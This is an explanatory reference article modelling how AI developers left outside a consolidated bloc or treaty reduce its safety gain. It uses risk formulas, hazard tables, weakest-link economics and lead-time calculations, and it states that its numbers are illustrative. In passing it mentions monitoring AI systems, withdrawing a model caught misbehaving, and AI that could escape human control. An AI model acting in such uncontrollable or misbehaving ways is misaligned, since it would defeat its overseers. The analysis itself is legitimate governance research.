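# How Much Outside AI Developers Erode the Risk Reduction from Consolidation

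## What consolidation is meant to do and how total risk is added up

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Some intend to go on to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Consolidation is the proposal that the leading developers merge into one program, or accept one binding regime, so that the world runs fewer dangerous experiments. Almost every version of the proposal leaves some developers out, and they can undo part of the safety gained by consolidating. How much they undo can be partly calculated.

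The dangerous experiments are *critical attempts*. A critical attempt is the building or deployment of an AI system so capable that nobody could correct a failure afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that humanity could probably survive cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, economic upheaval and AI-triggered wars. It treats a system able to disempower humanity permanently as a different kind of danger. It also predicts that the hardest problems of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) will appear only at capability levels where recovery is no longer possible. If so, developers can't fully prepare for a critical attempt by practising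 on weaker systems. "Catastrophe" here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, as it does in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development down.

### Who stays outside

The *bloc* is the group of developers that merge or accept one regime. An *outsider* is a developer outside the bloc that could make a critical attempt. Most AI projects are neither. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, so presumably only a few of the 72 would count as outsiders today.

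Foreign states are the most obvious outside developers, since no government can order another's laboratories to join. Hidden projects are harder to count. Scher and colleagues worry about secret state-backed work in countries that have signed an agreement, as well as open work in countries that have not. Private groups, including illicit ones, become a concern as the cost of training falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five more years, it would have fallen by a factor of 243, and a training run that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 41 of the same kind. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. If it does, a regime that relies on monitoring large data centers will miss more and more of the developers that pose a risk.

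The outsiders may also be less careful than the bloc. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors each decide alone whether a step is safe, and the least cautious one decides for everybody.

### Three live proposals

The narrowest proposal is a single Western project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, made a program modeled on the Manhattan Project its top recommendation because it wanted to win a race to AGI (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). The safety case for merging Western projects is that they would no longer race each other, and that thieves would have fewer separate security systems to break into. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines both effects and tentatively argues against the merger.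 Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a multinational version modeled on Intelsat, the organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. Partner countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions, and the United States would run the project day to day. China would remain outside the Western project and presumably outside the multinational one too, as would hidden projects anywhere.

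*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, presents a year-by-year scenario that includes China, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes the deal at its center. The United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them into data centers that each side may audit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train their own models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Other countries join later, roughly as observers, which the plan treats as a courtesy because none of them could do much with AI alone. The deal would still miss anything run on chips that the auditors never find, which the planners estimate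 at up to 1.5% of the existing stock.

The treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted in November 2025 is the strictest of these. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used roughly four times the upper limit. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. The coalition aims for worldwide membership, so the only projects outside it would be those in states that refuse to join and secret ones in member states. Members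 would use export controls and sanctions against states that refuse, and would disrupt a project directly if those failed.

### Adding up the risks

Suppose that *N* developers each make one critical attempt, that each attempt has a probability *p* of causing catastrophe, and that the attempts fail independently. The world comes through only if every one of them goes well. One attempt goes well with probability 1 − *p*, two with probability (1 − *p*)², and all *N* with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. What remains is the total risk:

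total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Rendall and colleagues quote a description of competing powers gambling on superintelligence as "global Russian roulette". The comparison is close, except that if any one power loses its gamble, everyone dies.

If eight developers each make one attempt with a 10% risk, all eight attempts go well with probability 0.9^8, about 43%, so the total risk is 57%. If all eight instead merge into one program that is no more careful than any of them was alone, it makes a single attempt and the total risk is 10%. The drop from 57% to 10% is the full benefit of consolidation in this example, and it comes only from making fewer attempts. The benefit is smaller in the running example, where six of the eight merge and two stay outside. The inputs to that example are illustrative, and the results are this reference's own arithmetic, not findings from the published literature.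 In particular, the 10% is not an expert estimate for one developer. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, but that figure is for the world as a whole. Spread over eight equal and independent developers, it would be about 1.3% each.

Probabilities are awkward to add. Eight risks of 10% make 57% and not 80%, and sixteen of them cannot make 160%. It is easier to work in *cumulative hazard*, written *H*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of avoiding catastrophe:

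*H* = −ln(1 − risk), and so risk = 1 − e^(−*H*)

When developers' risks are independent, their probabilities of avoiding catastrophe multiply. A developer's hazard is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so hazards add. A 10% risk is a hazard of 0.105, and each further developer at 10% adds another 0.105, regardless of how many there already are.

| Developers at 10% each | Percentages simply added | Total risk | Cumulative hazard |
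|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.105 |
| 2 | 20% | 19% | 0.211 |
| 4 | 40% | 34% | 0.421 |
| 8 | 80% | 57% | 0.843 |
| 16 | 160% | 81% | 1.686 |

In percentage points, however, the first developer adds 10 and the eighth adds only 4.8, because in more than half of all cases one of the other seven has already caused the catastrophe. The eighth developer still matters, because if the other seven were made safe, it would account for the full 10 points without being any more reckless than before.

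Hazards also add over time. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 after a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. It is therefore reasonable to treat a developer's whole dangerous period, with its many training runs and deployments, as one attempt with a single risk figure. Gan draws on a worked example from the AI Futures Project, which puts a 75% risk on developing at full speed from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. That risk is equivalent to a hazard of ln 4, or 1.386.

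The formula assumes that each additional developer adds its full hazard to the total, which favors consolidation. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing laboratories and makes the opposite assumption in the baseline: the industry's hazard at a given common pace is fixed, and each of *N* labs carries one *N*th of it. If three labs together create a 75% risk, each then has a hazard of 0.46, or a 37% risk. Under this assumption, a merger reduces risk only if the merged labs develop more slowly because they no longer compete. Gan also considers a fixed hazard for each lab, and in the calibrated cases total risk then rises with the number of labs.

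Which way of adding up risk is more accurate depends on whether a merger reduces the number of systems. Replacing six separately designed systems with one removes five chances of failure, but if the merged program still trains six systems, the total risk changes little.

Let *m* be the number of members in the bloc and *p* the *member risk*, the risk each would have posed had it stayed separate. Let *q* be the risk that the bloc causes catastrophe through anything it does. For a single merged program, setting *q* equal to *p* is a natural starting point. Reaching that level is harder in a regime like the one in AI 2040, where all the companies keep working. If six of them go on making separate attempts, each company's risk must fall from 10% to about 1.7% for *q* to be 10%. Under the MIRI treaty, *q* is meant to be near zero for as long as the halt lasts, because members would make no critical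 attempts.

### What the formula takes for granted

With a bloc in place, the total hazard is the bloc's own plus that of *k* outsiders, each with risk *r*. The *erosion* is the share of the bloc's risk reduction that is lost because outsiders may cause catastrophe anyway. In this basic model it equals 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*, so it depends on both the number of outsiders and how careful they are.

Their *lag*, the number of months by which an outsider trails the bloc in capability, is not, though it could matter a great deal. The lag of the nearest outsider is the bloc's *lead time*, which the bloc can use for safety work before making its own attempt. The benefit depends on the *safety learning rate*, *g*, the rate at which each month of such work lowers the cumulative hazard of an attempt. Scher and colleagues guess that a United States that paused alone would have around six months before the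 nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese pact without global enforcement would have perhaps a couple of years before the next developer did.

*Catch-up time* is the number of months the bloc could halt before the nearest outsider reaches its level. It can be longer than lead time, because an outsider that has been learning from the leader has less to learn from once the leader stops. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion model of restraint between countries, the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up.

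The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which would be false if everyone used a method with the same flaw. It assumes that every attempt takes place and is as dangerous as it would have been alone. But a safe system built by the bloc might prevent an outsider's later attempt from causing catastrophe, and the chance of this is the *closure probability*, *c*. The formula also assumes that outsiders neither speed up nor slow down when the bloc forms, and that having rivals doesn't change how careful the bloc is. All of these assumptions are false to some degree, and the errors don't all bias the estimate in the same direction. For instance, shared flaws reduce the gain from merging, while a high closure probability reduces the damage outsiders can do.

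The value *p* is also a simplification, because one number per developer covers all the kinds of danger that could end in a loss of control and leaves out their timing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI development carries several independent catastrophic risks, that alignment removes only one of them, and that some could strike long after the first AGI exists. Their reasoning applies the product formula to kinds of danger, while this example applies it to developers.

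Even models this simple can show which inputs change the total substantially and which barely affect it. If each developer's risk in the starting case is 2% instead of 10%, the total is 15% with eight developers and 2% with one. These totals are far below 57% and 10%, but the full merger still cuts the cumulative hazard eightfold, as it would at any other *p*. The formulas can't determine whether 2% or 10% is the better guess. Gan says of a far more detailed model that its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk, and the same is true of every number in the running example. The figures in circulation vary widely. The 10% that many experts give for extinction corresponds to a hazard of 0.105, and the 75% in the AI Futures Project's example corresponds to a hazard about thirteen times as large, though the two figures concern somewhat different events.

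## How the number and carefulness of outside developers limit the gain

Before consolidation, all *m* future members of the bloc and all *k* outsiders have to get through their attempts safely. The product formula for independent failures then gives

risk before = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m* × (1 − *r*)^*k*

Consolidation replaces the *m* separate chances of failure with the bloc's own risk, *q*, and leaves the outsiders as they were:

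risk after = 1 − (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*)^*k*

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain:

gain = (1 − *r*)^*k* × [(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)^*m*]

The bracket is the gain consolidation would bring if there were no outsiders. The factor in front of it is the probability that no outsider causes a catastrophe. The gain is multiplied by this probability because a safer bloc changes the outcome only if no outsider causes a catastrophe. The erosion, or the share of the gain that is lost, therefore equals the probability that at least one outsider causes a catastrophe, 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*.

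In the running example, suppose the six members' merged program has a 5% risk, half of what one member posed alone, because the former rivals no longer rush each other. The 5% figure is an optimistic guess, chosen for illustration like the other inputs.

| Outsiders | Risk before | Risk after | Gain in percentage points | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 5.0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Two at 10% each | 57.0% | 23.1% | 33.9 | 19% |
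| Two at 30% each | 74.0% | 53.5% | 20.5 | 51% |

Two outside developers reduce the gain by about a fifth if they are as careful as the members were before consolidation, and by half if they are careless. If each outsider poses a 10% risk, it takes seven to halve the gain, and at 2% each it takes 35.

The gain depends only modestly on the optimistic guess about *q*. If the merged program is no safer than one member was, so that *q* is 10%, the gain with two outsiders at 10% is 29.9 points instead of 33.9. Most of the gain comes from replacing six dangerous attempts with one, and the outsiders erode it by 19% under either value of *q*.

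How much outsiders erode the gain also depends partly on the unit used to measure it. Measured in cumulative hazard, they don't reduce it at all. Consolidation replaces six hazards of 0.105 with one of 0.051, so the total falls by 0.581 in every row of the table. This multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 1.79, regardless of who is outside. With no outsiders, that chance rises from 53% to 95%, and with two outsiders at 30%, it rises from 26% to 47%. The same factor adds fewer percentage points when the starting chance is lower. Percentage points are the right unit for weighing consolidation against its drawbacks, because they measure how much consolidation raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

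### The risk that a perfect bloc would leave

Even if the bloc becomes perfectly safe, so that *q* is zero, a total risk of 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k* remains. This equals the erosion, so each entry below gives both this remaining risk and the share of the gain that outsiders remove.

| Number of outsiders | 5% risk each | 10% each | 20% each | 30% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
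| 2 | 9.8% | 19.0% | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 27.1% | 48.8% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 41.0% | 67.2% | 83.2% |

With two outsiders at 10% risk each, the outsiders account for 19 of the 23 percentage points of risk that remain after the merger. Cutting the bloc's own risk from 5% to zero would remove only the other four. With two outsiders at 30% each, the same improvement would remove 2.5 of 53 points. So once a bloc is fairly safe, further effort probably does more good if it goes into changing what outsiders do than into making the bloc safer.

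Outsiders still account for most of the remaining risk when overall risk is much lower and the erosion looks negligible. If each developer carries a 1.3% risk, which corresponds to a 10% risk for the world as a whole, and the merger again halves that figure for the bloc, total risk falls from about 10% to 3.2% and the erosion is under 3%. Outsiders account for 2.6 of the 3.2 percentage points that are left. Erosion measures only how much outsiders reduce the value of merging, so it can be small even when they pose most of the remaining danger.

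The floor on total risk is highest when a developer acts alone. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critique of OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, points out that other companies might still deploy dangerous systems even if OpenAI made its own systems free of risk. In the example, total risk falls only from 57.0% to 52.2% if one of the eight developers becomes perfectly safe and the other seven stay at 10%. It falls to 19% if a bloc of six becomes perfectly safe.

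A published simulation by Gan provides a rough check on the formula. In its calibration for three racing labs, the total risk is 75%. If one lab limits capability research to 0.06% of its computing power while the others remain free to choose their own levels, the risk falls to 57%. Applying the same limit to all three labs lowers it to 6%. The formula for the floor, with one perfectly safe lab and two outsiders at 37% each, gives 60%. Gan's 57% is slightly lower mainly because the two rivals also slow down somewhat, which the basic model leaves out.

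### Fewer outsiders or more careful ones

Halving the number of outsiders lowers the floor almost as much as halving the risk that each one poses. Two outsiders at 10% each leave a floor of 19%. The floor falls to 10% if one drops out and to 9.75% if both stay but become half as risky. With four outsiders at 20% each, the floor is 59.0%. Halving their number lowers it to 36.0%, and halving the risk from each lowers it to 34.4%.

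The slight advantage of halving the risk comes from a small term in the algebra. Two outsiders at half the risk both get through with probability

(1 − *r*/2)² = 1 − *r* + *r*²/4

whereas one outsider at the full risk gets through with probability 1 − *r*. The difference, *r*²/4, is a quarter of a percentage point when *r* is 10% and 2.25 points when it is 30%. It becomes large only for outsiders that are almost certain to fail. One outsider at 90% leaves a floor of 90%, and two at 45% leave about 70%.

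Because the effects are so similar, the choice between the two depends mostly on cost and feasibility. Scher and colleagues want to reduce the number of outside developers. They argue that a halt must cover every country, because if only cautious developers stop, the others will carry on. They expect that their proposed coalition could attract nearly all other states, partly by offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

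However, a developer that joins the bloc also brings risks. If one of the two outsiders in the example joins and the bloc's risk stays at 5%, the total risk falls from 23.1% to 14.5%. But the new member might insist on a faster schedule, or the larger program might be harder to manage. If the bloc's own risk almost tripled, from 5% to 14.5%, recruiting the developer would no longer reduce the total. The bloc's risk can rise a fair amount before that happens, but admitting every developer on any terms could raise it that far.

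The alternative is to make outsiders safer by giving them safety methods. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) sorts safety work by whether it also makes AI more capable. Testing protocols, tools that detect harmful output, incident response procedures and basic shutdown mechanisms mostly don't, so a bloc could share them fairly freely. Research on alignment, and on supervising systems too capable for people to check directly, is harder to separate from capability research, so sharing it may bring the recipient closer to building something dangerous.

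In the model, this means that help meant to lower *r* could also raise *k*. Suppose the bloc publishes a method that halves each outsider's risk from 10% to 5% but also lets two developers who had been too weak to matter make critical attempts of their own. The floor would be 18.5% with four outsiders at 5%, compared with 19% with two at 10%, so the bloc would have gained almost nothing. Tools that do not add capability avoid this problem, but they may do less about the hardest alignment problems, and it is unclear how far they could lower *r*.

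### Unequal outsiders

Outsiders won't all be equally careful. If their risks are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the floor becomes

1 − (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₖ)

Two outsiders with risks of 30% and 2% leave a floor of 31.4%. The floor falls to 30% if the careful one joins the bloc or gives up, and to 2% if the careless one does. The rule that halving the number of outsiders is about as good as halving their risks no longer holds here, because removing one of the two lowers the floor by either 1.4 or 29.4 points, depending on which one it is.

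In hazard terms, the careless outside developer (30%) contributes 0.357 and the careful one (2%) contributes 0.020, so it takes about 18 careful developers to match one careless one. The number of outside developers is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless we also know something about how carefully they work.

Recruitment is likely to work best on careful developers, who would add the least risk if they stayed outside. A developer that takes the danger seriously has more reason to accept limits than one that dismisses it. If so, the developers left outside will tend to be riskier than the members were before they merged, and the rows with *r* at 10% make the proposal look better than it is. This pattern may be weaker for a Western bloc, because a careful Chinese developer could be outside simply because of its location.

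Using an average risk for all outsiders also introduces a small error. If one outsider has a 30% risk and another has a 2% risk, the floor is 31.4%, but using their 16% average for both gives 29.4%. Unequal risks always produce a higher floor than equal risks with the same average, so the basic formula slightly underestimates the floor whenever outsiders' risks differ.

The bloc will often not know which outside developers are careless, so the number of outsiders matters partly because each additional one might be. Suppose that each outsider has a one-in-five chance of being careless, with a risk of 30%, and otherwise has a risk of 2%. One such outsider adds an expected risk of 7.6%. With five, the chance that at least one is careless is 67%, and the expected floor is about 33%. Monitoring that identified the careless developer would let the bloc concentrate its pressure or help on that developer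 instead of spreading it over all five.

### Weakest-link models

Economists study a more extreme version of this in the theory of public goods, which are goods that benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. The usual assumption is that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his 1983 article on the subject, states the weakest-link rule as

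*X* = min *x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is what person *i* contributes and *X* is the amount that everybody gets. Only the smallest contribution counts.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies the idea to the probability that a system works, using a city wall as an example. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' total effort, one hard worker can make up for an idle one. If the city is only as safe as the lowest point of the wall, extra work anywhere else is wasted. Varian also describes a "best shot" case, in which there are several walls and only the highest matters.

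The model used so far sits awkwardly between the first two cases. Hazards add up, as the builders' efforts do. But a hazard can't fall below zero, so the bloc can remove its own and has nothing extra with which to offset anyone else's. That is why there is a floor. (A safe system that prevented outsiders' later attempts from causing catastrophe would change this.)

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, applies the strict weakest-link rule to AI. Each player chooses a level *x*, where a higher *x* means looser restrictions on the technology. A catastrophe follows if any player reaches a critical level, which is the same for everyone and unknown in advance. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the critical level is no higher than *x*, the total risk is *F*(*x*max), where *x*max is anyone's loosest choice. Additional players who choose *x*max or lower add nothing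 to the risk.

Polborn illustrates this with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The laws of physics determined whether a bomb of a given size would do that, and the uncertainty was about whether the scientists' calculations were right. If the first bomb didn't ignite the atmosphere, a second of the same size wouldn't either, so two countries testing identical bombs would have run the same risk as one.

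Applying the weakest-link rule to the running example changes almost every figure. Eight developers with a 10% risk each have a total risk of 10%, compared with 57% under the independent model. The merger lowers the total only if every outsider is safer than the bloc's members were before it.

| Outsiders | Risk before and after, independent failures | Gain in points | Risk before and after, weakest link | Gain in points |
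|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% → 5.0% | 41.9 | 10% → 5% | 5 |
| Two at 2% | 49.0% → 8.8% | 40.2 | 10% → 5% | 5 |
| Two at 10% | 57.0% → 23.1% | 33.9 | 10% → 10% | 0 |
| One at 30%, one at 2% | 63.5% → 34.8% | 28.7 | 30% → 30% | 0 |

Under the weakest-link rule, a single outsider with a 10% risk erases the whole gain. Adding more outsiders makes no difference if their risks are all known and equal. If their risks are unknown, the number matters because a larger group is more likely to include someone reckless. Varian similarly shows that when agents differ in how burdensome they find effort, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the agent who finds effort most burdensome determines its reliability.

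Which model is closer to the truth depends on why AI systems would fail. Scher and colleagues argue that the problem is how all current frontier systems are made. Automated training sets billions of numerical weights, which engineers cannot adjust by hand to give a system a chosen goal. If that method produces uncontrollable systems above some level of capability, every developer who uses it faces the same hidden threshold, as in Polborn's model. Mistakes specific to one developer, such as a skipped test or a badly secured data center, are closer to independent. Both kinds of failure seem likely, but nobody has measured how common each is.

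Hirshleifer also describes intermediate cases, in which the smallest contribution counts in full and the others count for less. A similar rule for hazards would count the largest in full and each of the others at, say, half. With two outsiders at 10%, total risk would fall from 37.8% to 16.8% when the six merge, a gain of 21 points. The weight of one half is arbitrary, but the example shows that moderate overlap in the hazards' causes reduces the benefit of merging without removing it.

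The economics of weakest-link goods gives some reason to hope that outside developers would be careful for their own sake. A person who shirks lowers the total by the full amount, and nobody else can make it up, so people gain little by leaving the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, with subjects who moved in sequence. As the theory predicts, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

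The hope probably doesn't carry over to AI, because restraint there requires giving up more than effort. In Polborn's model, a careful player is also less likely to win the competition, so careful players loosen their restrictions until they match the most reckless player. The weakest-link rule in the experiments, at least, didn't reward carelessness in this way, so we can learn little from them about developers who are racing.

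Blomquist and colleagues apply the weakest-link idea to policy. They compare AI safety to disease control, which needs surveillance everywhere because an outbreak in one place can spread to all the others, and suggest giving priority to basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where AI is developed or deployed. Such wide coverage makes sense mainly because no one knows which outside developer is the most dangerous. If that were known, under the strict weakest-link rule it would be best to put all the effort there.

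### When consolidation lowers risk at all

In the independent model, outsiders affect how much consolidation helps and have no effect on whether it helps. The factor (1 − *r*)^*k* is positive unless some outsider is certain to cause a catastrophe, so the gain has the same sign as the bracket. Consolidation lowers total risk whenever

*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

The right-hand side is the combined risk of the members had they stayed separate. For six members at 10% each, it is 46.9%, so the merged program could be more than four times as dangerous as any one member and still be less dangerous than the six separate programs combined. At lower risks the limit is roughly *m* times *p*. For six members at 1.3% each, it is 7.6%. If the six companies all keep making attempts under a set of rules, the condition is that the rules lower their combined risk.

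On these assumptions, consolidation is not pointless merely because China, or some hidden project, will remain outside. That conclusion would also require consolidation to change what the outsiders do. If a merger made the outsiders less careful, *r* would be higher after it than before, and their factor would no longer cancel out of the comparison.

The result also depends on whether developers' failures are independent. Under the weakest-link rule, merging lowers risk only if the bloc and all the outsiders are safer than an individual member was, and it raises risk if the bloc is more dangerous than both the old members and the worst outsider. If a badly run merger produces a bloc with a *q* of 20% alongside two outsiders at 10%, total risk falls from 57.0% to 35.2% when failures are independent but doubles from 10% to 20% under the weakest-link rule. Someone who expects AI systems to fail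 for a common reason should therefore demand a much safer bloc before supporting a merger than someone who expects separate accidents.

Even if failures are independent, the risk from outsiders can determine whether a merger is worthwhile. Consolidation also does harm, including by concentrating power in a few hands. Suppose a government considers that harm as bad as an extra 25 percentage points of catastrophe risk. It should then accept the merger if the two outsiders carry a 10% risk each, because the gain is 33.9 points, and reject it if they carry 30% each, because the gain is 20.5 points.

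## How an outsider's lag becomes time for safety work

So far the merged program's 5% risk has been a guess, but one way to derive it is from the outsiders' lag. A bloc that is ahead can delay its critical attempt and work on safety in the meantime. The benefit depends on how many months it has and how much each month of work reduces the risk.

### The safety learning curve

Suppose every month of safety work removes the same fraction of whatever hazard remains. After *L* months, the bloc's cumulative hazard is

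*H* = *h*₀ × e^(−*gL*)

where *h*₀ is the hazard of making the attempt at once and *g* is the safety learning rate. The hazard halves every (ln 2)/*g* months. If it halves every eight months, a merged program that starts with a 10% risk (a hazard of 0.105) has a hazard of 0.053 after eight months, which is a risk of 5.1%. The earlier guess therefore amounts to eight months of work at this rate.

| Months of safety work | Share of hazard left | Risk, starting from 10% | Risk, starting from 75% |
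|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10.0% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 71% | 7.2% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 50% | 5.1% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 25% | 2.6% | 29.3% |
| 24 | 12.5% | 1.3% | 15.9% |

If the risk starts at 10%, the first eight months lower it by 4.9 points and the next eight by 2.5. If it starts at 75%, they lower it by 25 points and then by 21. So a lead looks more valuable to someone who thinks AI is very dangerous, provided that safety work is equally productive in both cases, which it may not be. People often expect a high risk because they think alignment is hard, which is also a reason to expect a lower *g*.

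The eight months match the rate in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where *g* is 0.086 a month. That rate comes from two judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), not from evidence about how fast safety research progresses. The forecasters put the risk from full-speed development at 75% and thought a system of outside risk assessors could cut it to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. In hazard terms, the risk falls from 1.386 to 0.511.

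Gan represents the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period. Existing AI adds 0.018 to the hazard during the pause. The later hazard must then fall to 0.493, or 36% of its original value, which takes a year at a rate of 0.086 a month.

Gan assumes that the whole improvement comes from a year of research, which probably overstates the research's effect. The AI Futures Project wants risk assessors partly because they would do more than slow companies down. A company that had to stay under a risk limit would have reason to choose safer but costlier designs, monitor its AI systems more heavily, and withdraw a model it caught misbehaving. If these measures account for half of the fall in log hazard, the research halves the hazard only every 16 months.

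The rate also depends on how the bloc uses its computing power while it waits. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a lab learns something just by studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety, normally 5%. Under these assumptions, a bloc with a 10% starting risk can get very different results from the same year.

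| Use of computing power during a 12-month halt | Months to halve the hazard | Bloc's risk after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 16.1 | 6.1% |
| 5% goes to safety, as usual | 8.0 | 3.7% |
| 55% goes to safety, including all that capability research used | 3.7 | 1.1% |
| All of it goes to safety | 2.9 | 0.6% |

The simplest halt that the AI Futures Project describes, shown in the top row, requires companies to use all their computing power for outside customers. This is easy to check and keeps revenue coming in, but it gives up most of the safety work that the lead makes possible, and the forecasters treat it as a stopgap.

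A merger could also speed up safety work by pooling it. Gan's formula leaves this out because it makes learning depend on the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the total. If the square-root rule applied to the total, six equal developers that pooled their safety computing would learn about 1.7 times as fast as one of them, and the hazard would halve every 4.7 months instead of every eight. This is the most optimistic reading, because it assumes that six separate teams would have learned nothing from each other.

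### More outsiders usually mean a shorter lead

The bloc's lead time depends on the nearest outsider only, and with more outsiders it is more likely that one of them is close behind. Suppose the outsiders' lags are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 24 months. The nearest outsider trails by more than *t* months only if all *k* of them do, which has probability (1 − *t*/24)^*k*. Integrating this from 0 to 24 gives the average lead time:

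average lead time = 24/(*k* + 1) months

With two outsiders, the average lead is eight months, enough to halve the bloc's hazard in the running example.

| Outsiders | Average lead, months | Bloc's risk with exactly that lead | Average risk for the bloc | Chance that the lead is under 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3.7% | 4.3% | 13% |
| 2 | 8 | 5.1% | 5.7% | 23% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.1% | 6.5% | 33% |
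| 5 | 4 | 7.2% | 7.4% | 49% |
| 7 | 3 | 7.8% | 8.0% | 61% |

When the bloc's lead is uncertain, its average risk is somewhat higher than its risk at the average lead, because losing four months of lead raises the risk by more than gaining four months lowers it.

The table also shows a benefit of consolidation that the basic model leaves out. Before the merger, the leading developer in the running example has seven rivals, and the nearest is on average three months behind. After six developers merge, only two rivals remain, and the average lead grows to eight months. The lead grows even though no developer has sped up or slowed down, because the leader is no longer racing five of the developers that were close behind it.

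The bloc gains time for safety work only if it includes the leading developer. If membership were random, one of the two outsiders would be the leader a quarter of the time, and the bloc would have no lead to use. Membership would not be random in practice, and a Western merger would probably include the current leader, but the merged developer might lose the lead later.

How much another outsider shortens the lead also depends on how independent its lag is from the others'. Two outsiders that copy the bloc's methods may have almost the same lag, in which case the second hardly shortens the lead. If all outsiders' lags were identical, the average lead would stay at 12 months no matter how many outsiders there were.

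Lead time also affects which outsider the bloc should recruit. If one outsider is six months behind and another is 18 months behind, recruiting the nearer one triples the bloc's lead and lowers its own risk from 6.1% to 2.2%, while recruiting the other leaves the lead unchanged. The nearest outsider may not be the most careless, so the bloc may have to choose between lengthening its lead and removing the worst hazard.

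### Why a halted leader can wait longer than its lead

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It attributes the difference to how much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered, and they train models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. If the United States halted, Chinese companies would have less and less to copy, and their progress would slow.

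*Agreements Have a Clock* models this with two countries. Capability is an index that runs from 0, for AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress depends on research computing power, which doubles every six months, and on the AI's capability, because AI helps with the research. Quadrupling the computing power doubles the speed of progress. With the same computing power, research goes ten times as fast at the top of the index as at the bottom. A leader at full speed needs about 15 months for the first half of the index and three months for the second.

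The model includes two hazards. Running AI of a given capability adds hazard every month, and training more capable AI adds hazard with each advance in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion, which gives the exponential curve used above. After a halt, only the hazard from running existing AI remains, and it gradually falls. The follower faces the same hazards once it reaches the bottom of the index, but it accumulates safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader.

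The follower's own research and its copying both contribute to its speed:

follower's speed = *a* + δ × gap

Here *a* is the speed of the outsider's own research, the gap is the difference in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that the outsider closes each month by copying, which Gan calls "diffusion". In the full model *a* rises over time, but holding it constant makes the catch-up time simple enough to derive by hand.

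When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed. Solving that equation gives

gap after *t* months = (initial gap + *a*/δ) × e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

Setting the gap to zero and writing *u* for δ × (initial gap)/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, gives the catch-up time:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*)/δ

The lead time is shorter. If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, its lag is the initial gap divided by its total speed, *a* + δ × (initial gap). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves an expression in *u* alone:

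catch-up time ÷ lead time = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

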